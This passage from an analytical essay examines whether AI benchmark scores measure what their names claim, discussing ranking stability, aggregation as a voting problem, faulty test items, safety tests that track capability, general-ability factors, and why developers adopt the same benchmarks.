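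The calculation assumes that errors in the answer key affect all models equally, which becomes less likely as models improve. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models using new labels for the same pictures. The old and new scores rose together among weaker models, but less closely among stronger ones. Several of the stronger models agreed with the new labels more often than ImageNet's original labels did, so a strong model can lose points on the original benchmark for a correct answer.

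A test can also be too easy or too hard and still rank models correctly. Recht and colleagues illustrate this by giving each picture a difficulty and each model a skill, $s$. The higher the skill relative to the difficulty, the likelier a correct answer. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the model's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

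Here $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If two models have skills of 1 and 2, they score 76% and 92% on a test with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$. On a harder test with $\mu=0.5$, they score 64% and 86%. Both scores fall, and the stronger model's falls less, but their order can't change because accuracy always rises with skill.

Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration of how the pattern could arise and don't claim it is the true explanation. The illustration assumes that a single number describes how good a model is. If one model is better at recognising animals and another at recognising tools, their ranking will depend on the mix of pictures.

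A ranking that holds after such changes supports the claim that one model is better than another at a certain kind of task. But a score of 85% doesn't show that the model would recognise 85% of pictures in use, since a different choice of photographs could have moved the score by many points. Claims that a model has matched human performance are weak for the same reason.

A ranking can't supply the evidence needed for claims about general ability. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare benchmarks for "visual understanding" to a fictional museum, from a children's book, that supposedly contains everything in the world. Any benchmark is a finite collection that somebody chose, so a high score can't establish a general ability to understand images. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, argue that ImageNet's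 pictures are stereotypical and overly simple examples of their classes. Salaudeen and Hardt caution against extending their result to benchmarks used to measure what a model can do. If their argument applies to release reports, it supports the order of the models in a table much more than the accompanying capability claims.

### Does the argument apply to language models?

Hardt's own essay gives reasons to doubt that it does. In the ImageNet era, researchers generally trained their models on the same pictures, so a higher score usually meant a better design or training method. Companies now train language models on their own data and rarely disclose what it contains. One model may have been trained on far more material resembling a particular test. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who has prepared better for the exam.

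In terms of the illustration above, preparation adds a different amount to a model's skill on each test, so two tests of the same construct may rank the same models differently. To correct for this, Hardt proposes training every model on the same practice material before testing it. How much preparation matters depends on the reader's purpose. A customer may not care why a model is good at tax questions if the advantage carries over to their own. A researcher who wants to know which training method is better, or a regulator worried about unfamiliar tasks, has more reason to care.

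### Combining many tests is a voting problem

ImageNet models only had to classify images, but people use language models for almost anything, so evaluators often combine results from many tasks into one ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat this as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores, while others, including HELM, a large collection of language tasks, count how often each model beats another.

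The second method can produce odd results. The table gives invented scores for three models on five tasks.

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 75 | 50 |
| Mathematics | 90 | 88 | 60 |
| Physics | 70 | 66 | 55 |
| Law | 40 | 60 | 45 |
| Medicine | 30 | 50 | 35 |

If only A and B compete, A wins three tasks to two and ranks first. Suppose C then joins, losing to B on all five tasks and beating A on two. A now has six wins, three over B and three over C. B has seven, two over A and five over C, so B ranks first even though neither A's scores nor B's have changed.

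Changing the counting rule can't remove every problem of this kind. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule based only on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt restate them for benchmarks:

- No single task determines the whole ranking.
- A model that beats another on every task ranks above it.
- The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task.
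- The rule works for any possible pattern of results among three or more models.

Counting wins violates the third condition. Averaging avoids the problem in the example, since B averages 67.8 and A averages 62 whether or not C takes part. But averaging gives more influence to tasks where scores vary widely. Suppose someone replaces three-quarters of the answers in the law and medicine tests with random ones. B would still lead on both, but by about 5 points instead of 20. A's small leads on the other three tasks would then give it the higher average.

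Zhang and Hardt measured how much such irrelevant changes could alter the rankings on 18 benchmarks. The more a benchmark's tasks disagreed about the order of the models, the less stable its overall ranking was. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six varied tasks, adding random labels could reverse the order of 54% of pairs among the top 100 models and move one model by 85 places. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight more similar language tasks, such changes reversed at most 12% of pairs. These are the worst cases Zhang and Hardt's search found, so ordinary noise would change the rankings less. They still point to a dilemma, because a benchmark whose tasks all agree is stable but provides little more information than a single test.

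In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) suggest using other voting rules and note that benchmark makers seldom defend their choice to average scores. Composite scores such as the Intelligence Index depend on choices like this. Companies avoid part of the problem by listing separate scores in their release reports, but a reader who wants to know which model is best overall must still decide how much each test should count.

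### When models are better than their graders

Hardt also worries that models are overtaking the people who grade them. This matters more for benchmarks such as GDPval, where a grader has to judge professional work, than for tests with a fixed answer or a program that checks the result. Expert graders are expensive, so many evaluators use another language model as a judge. Hardt says such judges tend to favour their own answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds that their verdicts can depend on the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers.

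Evaluators can correct some of this bias by having experts grade a sample of the same answers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of expert grades would. An evaluator with 500 expert grades and unlimited verdicts from the judge would learn no more than one with 1,000 expert grades alone. In their experiments, the benefit was even smaller.

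### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani and colleagues argue that success in machine learning depends partly on luck, because a method has to suit whichever tests the field has adopted. They call this the benchmark lottery. To demonstrate it, they ranked 55 models on every possible combination of four of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. Across the 70 rankings, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

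They found similar disagreement when they compared seven methods on 46 Atari games. Rankings on individual games had an average correlation of only about 0.49 with the overall ranking. For 32 models on 19 image tasks, the average was about 0.60, and on some tasks models with better overall scores tended to do worse.

These results are compatible with ImageNot's, because rankings can be stable within one kind of task and still vary between kinds. Salaudeen and Hardt changed the pictures and classes but kept the task of naming what a picture shows. The 19 image tasks range from naming flowers to estimating the distance to the nearest vehicle, so a model could easily be good at one and bad at another.

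The SuperGLUE result also partly reflects how similar the models were. Many were slightly modified Transformers, the design behind today's language models. Counting winners ignores the size of each lead, so some changes at the top may be due to chance. The choice of tasks mattered less than the number of winners might suggest, since 49 of the 55 models never came first with any set of four tasks.

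More recent evidence on AI agents also suggests that rankings are fairly stable within a benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tested whether a subset of a benchmark's tasks could reproduce the full ranking. When the subset was made up of medium-difficulty tasks, the correlation with the full ranking stayed above 0.87 on every benchmark that had enough of them. It fell as low as 0.56 on SciCode, which had only a few.

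Still, the lottery can affect which ideas researchers pursue. Seven of the eight tasks that Dehghani and colleagues count in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, require a model to relate two or more pieces of text. They argue that this format favours Transformers, and that other, equally reasonable tasks might have encouraged work on different designs. ImageNot is some reassurance for image recognition, but nobody has run a comparable experiment for language.

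Because of the lottery, anyone comparing models has a reason to want tests agreed before the results are known. If the developers of those 55 models could each choose four SuperGLUE tasks after seeing the results, six of them could truthfully publish a table with their own model on top, but only one could if they had to agree on the tasks in advance. The agreed tasks might still favour one model by luck, but no developer could have picked them because its own model did well. Release reports provide only part of this protection, because each company can still run many public benchmarks and then choose which results to publish.

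## Do current benchmarks measure what their names say?

Agreeing on tests in advance stops a developer from picking the ones that suit its own model. It doesn't help much if a test of reasoning measures something else, because every developer's score will then be misleading in the same way. Researchers have checked benchmark labels by reading the papers that introduced the tests, looking for faults in individual items, and comparing how models rank on tests with the same label and with different ones.

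### Definitions and evidence in benchmark papers

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of benchmark papers. The team started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and screening by a language model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers, kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models, and answered a fixed list of questions about each one.

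The reviewers asked about each step from the concept a benchmark is meant to measure to the final score, looking for practices that make the score easier to interpret. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the concept is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve the problems, and the scoring rule gives a point for each answer that exactly matches the official one.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
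|---|---|
| A definition of the concept | 78.2% |
| Some evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar concepts | 35.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

About a fifth of the papers (21.8%) don't define what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions in the other papers to be contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of all the benchmarks rest on a widely accepted definition. A contested definition is still much better than none, because a reader who disagrees with it knows what the score is supposed to mean.

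Nearly half of the papers (46.6%) offer no evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers accepted as evidence a mere suggestion that a paper's design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Most (84%) give no uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so readers have to work out whether one model's lead over another could be chance. They can estimate some of the uncertainty from the number of test items, but not how much a model's score varies when someone repeats the test.

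Benchmark developers often chose items for convenience. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the items came from readily available datasets, and in another 27.0%, some did. Bean and colleagues use the AIME mathematics contest to show why this matters. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems contain numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do very well on them and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

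These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A test can also be valid even if the paper introducing it doesn't argue that it is. Most of the tests that recur in the release reports of 2026, including BrowseComp, GDPval and Humanity's Last Exam, came out after the period the review covers. The review is therefore better evidence that the field usually requires little of new benchmarks than that any particular benchmark is flawed.

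### Faulty items

A carefully defined benchmark can still fail because its items are faulty. Wang and colleagues searched for such faults with Auto Benchmark Audit, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The agent reads an item's instructions, the files and software supplied with it, and the answer key or grading program. They ran it on 34,285 items from 168 benchmarks, including the frontier tests listed earlier and a large group from a 2025 academic conference.

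The auditor looks for three kinds of fault:

- **Instructions.** An item tells the model to sort some records, but the grading program accepts only a descending order based on a second field that the instructions never mention.
- **Environment.** An item tells the model to inspect a project's history with the program git, but nobody has installed git on the machine.
- **Evaluation.** The grading program rejects a correct solution because its output lacks a line break at the end.

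The auditor calls a fault major if it makes the item unsolvable as written, and minor if someone with enough expertise could get around it. The auditor reported at least one major fault in 25.7% of the items and only minor faults in another 15.1%.

A model that fails the sorting item may still be good at sorting. Worse, this kind of fault can reward contamination, because a model trained on the answer could account for the unmentioned field.

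The rate of major faults varied by more than a factor of three between fields:

| Field | Benchmarks | Items | Items with a major fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Images with text | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% |
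| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% |

Mathematics probably does best because most of its items have one numerical answer and need no software. About two-thirds of the faults in mathematics items came from unclear instructions. Safety items often require a grader to judge several aspects of a long answer, and about half of their faults were in the evaluation.

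These figures depend on the auditor, a language model that makes mistakes. Reviewers checked 56 of its major findings on frontier benchmarks by hand, fully agreeing with 73% and at least partly agreeing with 91%. Because the sample is small, the 73% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. If that 73% held for all the auditor's major findings, the share of items with a major fault would be about 19% rather than 26%. Agreement was higher on SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor could also read records of models attempting the tasks, and reviewers fully agreed with 92% of the 25 findings they checked.

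The auditor did worse against lists of faults that other people had compiled. Only 41% to 58% of its findings clearly matched an entry on the three lists that Wang and colleagues used. But such lists are incomplete, so a finding that isn't on one may still be right. For example, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed repairs to 22 of its tasks. Reviewers checked 11 of the auditor's findings on other tasks and fully agreed with eight.

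The auditor also misses faults. It found 14 of the 21 that Wang and colleagues identified in the maintainers' repairs. For the table above, it worked without records of models' attempts. When it worked that way, it gave a major rating to only about half of the items it rated major when it had the records. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 25.7%. Most of the checks used coding, agent and science tests, so the high figures for medicine and safety are less certain than the rest.

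Removing the flagged items raised models' average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. One would expect roughly that increase from removing items that no model could solve fairly. The removal also changed some rankings, which is a bigger problem for anyone using the results to choose a model. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since Terminal-Bench 2 had only 89 tasks before the removal.

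### How correlations can test a label

A test may measure the wrong thing even if all its items work. Checks of convergent and discriminant validity, which compare tests of the same quality and tests of different qualities, can reveal this. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske pointed out that the testing method can distort these comparisons. Suppose a psychologist measures both anxiety and sociability in two ways, with questionnaires and with interviews of the person's friends. The two measures of anxiety should agree, although the methods differ. If the anxiety questionnaire agrees more closely with the sociability questionnaire than with the interviews about anxiety, both questionnaires may partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

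Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring every quality by every method and putting all the correlations in a grid they called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Desai and colleagues adapted the idea to AI benchmarks. They sorted 56 benchmarks under 11 labels, four for capabilities and seven for safety, based on how each benchmark's creators or an earlier large study described what it measured. They then ran 53 models on the benchmarks. They dropped four saturated benchmarks and four whose scores depended too much on whether a model put its answer in the required form, leaving 48.

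For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated how similarly the two ranked the models. If there are $n$ models and no ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks on the two tests, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models rank first to fifth on one test, and on another the top two swap places and so do the bottom two. Four models have each moved by one place, so the squared changes in rank add up to 4 and the correlation is $1-24/120=0.8$.

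Nobody designed benchmarks to fill Campbell and Fiske's grid, so they fill it unevenly. For example, there may be several multiple-choice tests of knowledge but none that uses free-form answers. Desai and colleagues therefore mostly compared the average agreement between tests with the same label with the average agreement between tests with different labels.

### Safety tests often disagree, or track capability

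Tests with the same safety label agreed much less than tests with the same capability label, with an average correlation 0.29 lower. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe text, many pairs of tests with the same label had correlations near or below zero, so a model that did well on one test was no more likely than other models to do well on the second.

These weak correlations don't prove that the tests are bad. A word such as "bias" covers many kinds of behaviour, and a model could avoid stereotypes about women while giving worse advice to people with foreign names. Desai and colleagues accept that this variety may explain the weak correlations. If it does, a company that reports one bias test has told its readers little about other kinds of bias.

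The method can also show that a test measures what its name says. A refusal test checks whether a model turns down harmful requests, but a model could get full marks by turning down everything. Researchers created over-refusal tests to catch models that reject harmless requests. The two kinds of test had an average correlation of −0.42, so models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. The tests appear to measure different things, as intended.

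Other safety tests mainly track how capable a model is, as Ren, Basart and colleagues had found two years earlier in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave 26 chat models 12 capability tests and combined the results into a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. They then calculated each safety test's rank correlation with the capability score, counting a higher result on a safety test as safer.

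| Safety test | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answering in ways people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information | Social bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
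| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, the American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. TruthfulQA therefore tracked general capability about as closely as those two sections track each other. Ren and colleagues found strong correlations with general capability for about half of the safety benchmarks they examined. They warn of the jangle fallacy, a psychologists' term for assuming that two things are different because they have different names.

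A company that trains a larger model will usually get a better TruthfulQA score without doing any work on safety, and can then present the improvement as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing and suggest that companies do it for public relations and researchers do it to win grants. They show that the opportunity for safetywashing exists, but they did not measure anyone's motives.

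A safety improvement can be real even if it correlates strongly with capability. More capable models may well repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits their users whatever the cause. But a reader who already knows the capability scores learns very little from the TruthfulQA score. The smaller correlations in the table deserve caution, because with only 26 models a correlation of about 0.3 could easily arise by chance.

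### BBQ and the effect of format

BBQ is the clearest case of a benchmark whose label may mislead readers of release reports, which sometimes include no other bias test. In one item, the model reads only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and must answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it has absorbed a stereotype, or because it misread the passage.

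Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, correlated more strongly with the reasoning tests than with the other bias tests. The average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher with the reasoning tests (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). To check whether their method would make any benchmark look mislabeled, they also applied it to OR-Bench, an over-refusal test. OR-Bench correlated much more strongly with the other over-refusal tests than with any group of capability tests.

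The two BBQ rows in the table above suggest that the problem is which scores companies report. BBQ contains ambiguous questions and, for comparison, versions with enough information for a definite answer, which are essentially reading exercises. The accuracy figure that Desai and colleagues analysed averages both kinds. BBQ also has a separate bias score, which companies report less often. A company could give a more informative result, without writing a new test, by publishing that score and separate results for the ambiguous questions. Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind has instead reported accuracy on the questions with enough information as a safety result.

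The format of a test also affects which other tests it resembles. Desai and colleagues examined the reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, and estimated how much a shared concept and a shared format each added to the similarity between two tests. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they classified format only by whether a language model graded the test, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to about zero.

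These numbers probably overstate the effect of format. In this comparison, every test graded by a language model is a refusal test, and all but one of the refusal tests are graded that way. The calculation therefore can't fully separate the effect of how tests are graded from the effect of whether they test refusal or capability. However, the one exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, produced a ranking of models more similar to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of the other refusal tests.

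Comparing bias tests provides better evidence, because several measure both race and gender bias. If the labels were accurate, a model's gender scores should agree across benchmarks. But the average correlation between gender and race scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than between gender scores from different benchmarks, so the scores depended more on the benchmark than on the kind of bias it was supposed to measure.

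### Reasoning and knowledge tests rank models alike

Capability tests have the opposite problem. Their results agree well with each other, but about equally well whether or not the tests share a label. Apart from summarisation, which did stand out, the average correlation between two tests was the same to two decimal places whether their capability labels matched or differed. A reasoning test predicted a model's rank on a knowledge test about as well as on another reasoning test.

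Desai and colleagues checked this using the answers to individual questions. They used a simple formula from educational testing, in which the probability that model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly depends on the model's ability $\theta_m$ and the item's difficulty $b_i$:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_i)}}$$

For each pair of tests, the researchers fitted the formula twice, once giving each model a single ability and once giving it a separate ability for each test. They then used both versions to predict answers they had held back. If the tests measure different abilities, the second version should predict noticeably better.

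Using separate abilities hardly improved the formula's predictions for reasoning and knowledge tests. The rate at which it gave a higher probability to a correct answer than to a wrong one rose by 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, and by 0.016 for two reasoning tests. The reasoning tests apparently had slightly less in common with each other than with the knowledge tests. By comparison, the rate rose by 0.062 for a refusal test paired with an over-refusal test.

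The test setup may have blurred the difference between reasoning and knowledge. It initially limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves an ordinary chat model no room to work through a problem in writing. Some samples were also small. Only 30 questions came from MATH, so chance alone could shift a model's score by nine points or more. But the result held both for models released before October 2024 and for newer ones.

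### One general ability, or tests that can't tell abilities apart?

This pattern has two main interpretations. One is that models have a general ability, and a model that reasons better also knows more. Psychologists have debated a similar idea about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed a general factor to explain why those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The other is that the tests fail to isolate the abilities they are named for. Nearly all of them require a model to understand instructions and answer in a particular form, so all their rankings may partly reflect those skills.

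Several researchers have found what looks like a general ability in language models, and Kearns (2026) summarises the main results in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 language models and tried to match their test results to separate abilities from a theory of human intelligence, but the match was poor. A statistical model with one factor common to all the tests and one narrower factor fitted much better. They called the common factor "artificial general ability", and it accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a single component explained about 80% of the variation among 77 language models.

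These percentages sound like additional evidence for a general ability, but they mostly restate the fact that the tests are correlated. If $n$ tests all have the same correlation $r$ with each other, the share of the variation explained by the first principal component is

$$\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

The 12 capability tests that Ren and colleagues used had an average correlation of 0.675. If every pair of tests had exactly that correlation, the first principal component would explain 70% of the variance in scores. It actually explained 71%. A large first component will appear whenever all the tests are strongly correlated, whatever the reason.

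Predicting performance on other tasks is better evidence. Ruan and colleagues calculated three components from standard test results and used them to predict how models would do on more complex tasks. Using weaker models' results, they predicted stronger models' performance more accurately than they could from model size or computing power. This suggests that the components measure something that carries over to tasks outside the original tests. But since the predictions used three components, they don't establish that it is a single ability.

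Model size is one possible cause of the correlations. If a school gives mathematics and reading tests to children aged five to fifteen, the scores will be strongly correlated, mainly because older children do better at both. Collections of language models vary in size much as these children vary in age. Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, analysed 4,395 models ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The scores came from 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice puzzles on topics such as logic, dates and sarcasm.

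The average rank correlation between two parts was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. The standard formula for such an adjustment shows how this can happen. If two tests have a correlation of $r_{xy}$ with each other, and correlations of $r_{xz}$ and $r_{yz}$ with size, the correlation that remains is

$$\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

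If each test had a correlation of 0.55 with size, for example, controlling for size would reduce a correlation of 0.64 between them to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the agreement, but much of it remains.

Kearns then tried to separate size from ability more formally. The starting point is a factor model, which treats each test score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error:

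$$x=Lf+e$$

Here $x$ is the list of a model's scores, $f$ its abilities, $L$ the weight of each ability in each test, and $e$ the errors, such as those caused by confusing wording. In the ordinary version of this analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. Kearns changed the analysis to let a model's size influence its abilities, and rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and to make a rise from 90% to 95% count for more than one from 50% to 55%.

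With both changes, the dominant factor disappeared, and three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first mattered most for simple tasks such as counting objects, the second for tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third for keeping track of several steps. Kearns concludes that the supposed general ability was mostly a stand-in for size.

However, the thesis also includes a version with the rescaled scores but without size, and its three factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. Rescaling the scores evidently broke up the dominant factor, and including size made almost no difference. This undermines the conclusion about size, though it shows that a seemingly general factor can depend on how the scores are scaled. The new method also did not clearly predict better. When Kearns held back one part of the benchmark at a time, the new method beat a version of Ruan and colleagues'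 method on 12 of the 19 parts, but the average improvement could easily have been chance ($p=0.64$).

Another difficulty is that many models on the public leaderboard Kearns used are slightly altered copies of one another. Ilić and Gignac had cut 3,862 models from the same source to 591, partly for this reason, while Kearns kept nearly all of them. Because every question was multiple choice, the shared format may also explain some of the remaining correlation.

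If larger models are better at almost everything because training them produces a real general ability, adjusting for size also removes part of that ability from the comparison. Statistics can't settle whether that explanation is right. In the school example, comparing only children of the same age would show which are ahead for their age, but not that ten-year-olds are no better at mathematics than six-year-olds.

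Researchers could help decide between the two interpretations by training copies of one model on extra mathematics and checking whether their scores on history or law tests also rise. They could also test each ability in several formats, as Campbell and Fiske recommended. None of these studies took either approach.

Some general difference between strong and weak models seems likely. It is too consistent across collections of models, and too useful for prediction, to come only from answer formats. But most of the evidence comes from question-and-answer tests, and from collections in which some models are hundreds of times larger than others. The leading models of late 2026 are much closer in strength, and their developers increasingly report results on agent tasks. Among these models, differences in particular abilities may matter more than the general difference.

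If a release report lists scores on 12 tests with an average correlation of 0.675, combining them gives a dependable measure of whatever the tests have in common, but not 12 separate findings about reasoning, knowledge and the rest. To show that a model is unusually good at reasoning, its developer would need to show that it does better on reasoning tests than its other scores would predict, preferably on tests in several formats.

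## When is agreement among developers evidence that a benchmark is good?

Competing companies report some benchmarks despite weaknesses like these, and their agreement could still count in a test's favour. If ten companies each examined a test and decided it was sound, an outsider would have good reason to trust it, even without seeing what they had examined. But if nine reported the test only because the tenth had, the outsider would know little more than the tenth company's opinion.

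Developers agree on a fairly small group of tests. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded the benchmarks that eleven developers named in press releases and company blogs announcing 139 models during 2025, excluding technical documents. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. The most common, the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics contest, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common in only 16%. The few common tests could have spread for several reasons other than being better than the rest.

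### Copying

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can all make the same wrong choice by learning from each other. Suppose developers choose in turn between test A and test B, one of which is better. Each developer's private study identifies the better test 70% of the time. Each also sees which test the earlier developers chose, but not what their studies found.

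Suppose the first two developers choose A, and the third developer's own study favours B. The third developer can infer from the earlier choices that two studies favoured A. Since all three studies are equally reliable, it should choose A. The fourth developer realises that the third would have chosen A whatever its study found, so the third choice provides no new information. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also chooses A, as does every developer after it. Bikhchandani and colleagues called this an informational cascade, and it can happen even when every developer is diligent and honest.

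An outsider who counts the developers using A will greatly overestimate the evidence. If the odds that A is better start out even, each independent verdict for A multiplies them by 0.7/0.3. After $n$ independent verdicts for A, the odds are

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{n}$$

If ten developers independently choose A, the odds that it is the better test are about 4,800 to 1, a probability of 99.98%. If eight of them merely copied the first two, only two verdicts count, and the odds fall to about 5.4 to 1, or 84%. About one such agreement in six would then be on the worse test. Someone who sees only the ten names can't tell which case applies.

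Agreement produced by a cascade should also be fragile. Suppose someone publishes an audit of test A with findings that are ten times as likely if A is the worse test. If ten developers had chosen A independently, the odds would still be about 480 to 1 in its favour, but after a cascade they would be nearly 2 to 1 against it, and developers should start to abandon it.

AI companies probably know more than the developers in this example. A company that runs a benchmark repeatedly while training a model can read the model's answers and notice broken items. If a developer's private verdict is right 90% of the time, its own study gives it odds of 9 to 1, which outweigh the 5.4 to 1 it can infer from the others, so it would break the cascade. The developers in the example also can't talk to each other, whereas real engineers do, and they change employers. Copying alone is therefore unlikely to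 explain why large developers keep reporting a test for years, though it may explain why they first try it.

Researchers have adopted tests for reasons that had little to do with quality. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, describe how this usually happens. A team chooses a dataset because it is available or convenient. If the team's model does well, later teams have to use the same dataset to show that theirs is better, and after enough citations people assume that the field has vetted it. Bill Highleyman saw this happening in the 1960s to his collection of 1,800 handwritten characters from 50 people. He suggested that it might serve as a temporary standard because so many researchers were already using it, but warned that a formal standard should be "well thought out and certainly more complete than this data of mine".

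*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, gives the example of a photograph known as Lena, on which researchers tested image-processing methods for decades. According to the most credible account, the first to use it chose it because they needed a picture and someone happened to walk in with a recent issue of *Playboy*. The review also cites a study of 3,765 benchmarks, of which only a small minority became widely used. Early luck could produce that pattern, but so could a field that tries many tests and keeps the good ones.

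### Waiting for everyone else

A cascade can happen only when developers are uncertain which test is better. But developers can also stay on a test they all know is worse, because a score is more useful if rivals report the same test.

Suppose a developer gains 3 from reporting the better of two tests or 2 from reporting the worse one, plus 4 times the share of other developers who report the same test. If everyone reports the worse test, each gains $2+4=6$. A developer that switches alone gains only 3, because it has nobody to compare itself with. If everyone switched, each would gain $3+4=7$.

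Let $x$ be the share of other developers who have moved to the better test. Moving pays when

$$3+4x>2+4(1-x)$$

which simplifies to $x>3/8$. With nine developers, each has eight others to watch and gains from moving only after more than three of them have moved. Until then, everyone may sensibly wait for somebody else.

Quality still matters in this example. If everyone already reports the better test, a developer would benefit from switching to the worse one only after more than five-eighths of the others had switched, so the group is harder to move in the wrong direction. Quality also matters more when matching rivals matters less. If the 4 were a 1, a developer that moved alone would gain 3, the same as before it moved, and any further improvement in the better test would make moving first worthwhile.

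The example leaves out that a company can report both tests in its release report. It can add the better one to its table and keep the old one for comparison, though this means running an extra test. Once enough rivals have done the same, all of them can drop the old test without losing much. Coordination is therefore a better explanation for why developers are slow to drop a poor test than for why they might be slow to try a good one. In Baack and colleagues' data, 71.9% of the benchmarks that developers named in 2025 were no more than about three years old, so developers are willing to try new tests.

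The AIME contest also shows how an outside event can help developers switch benchmarks together. Its organisers write new problems every year, so each developer knows which edition its rivals are likely to report next. In Baack and colleagues' ranking of the most popular tests for 2025, the new edition came first and the 2024 edition was still fifth. New problems also reduce the risk of contamination, so developers had good reason to switch both to keep their results comparable with rivals' and to measure capability more reliably.

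Defenders of benchmarks can reply that coordination is useful in itself. In the example, nine developers who all report the worse test gain 6 each, while a developer that reports a test nobody else uses gains 3 at most. If the developers can't agree on the better test, they are right to share the worse one. Interviews with language researchers in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) suggest that something like this happened in the 1990s. Some of the researchers saw benchmarks as a way to organise progress after conferences grew too large for everybody to know each other.

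Even Highleyman's incomplete collection was useful. Two researchers had reported that their method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters. When Highleyman and a colleague reproduced the method and tried it on the shared collection, it recognised 19.6%.

This is a good defence of using a common test, but the more developers gain from reporting the same one, the weaker their agreement is as evidence of its quality.

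### Legitimacy and prestige

Organisations also copy each other to look respectable. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that three kinds of pressure make organisations in the same field more alike, without necessarily making them more efficient. Each of these pressures could affect the choice of benchmarks.

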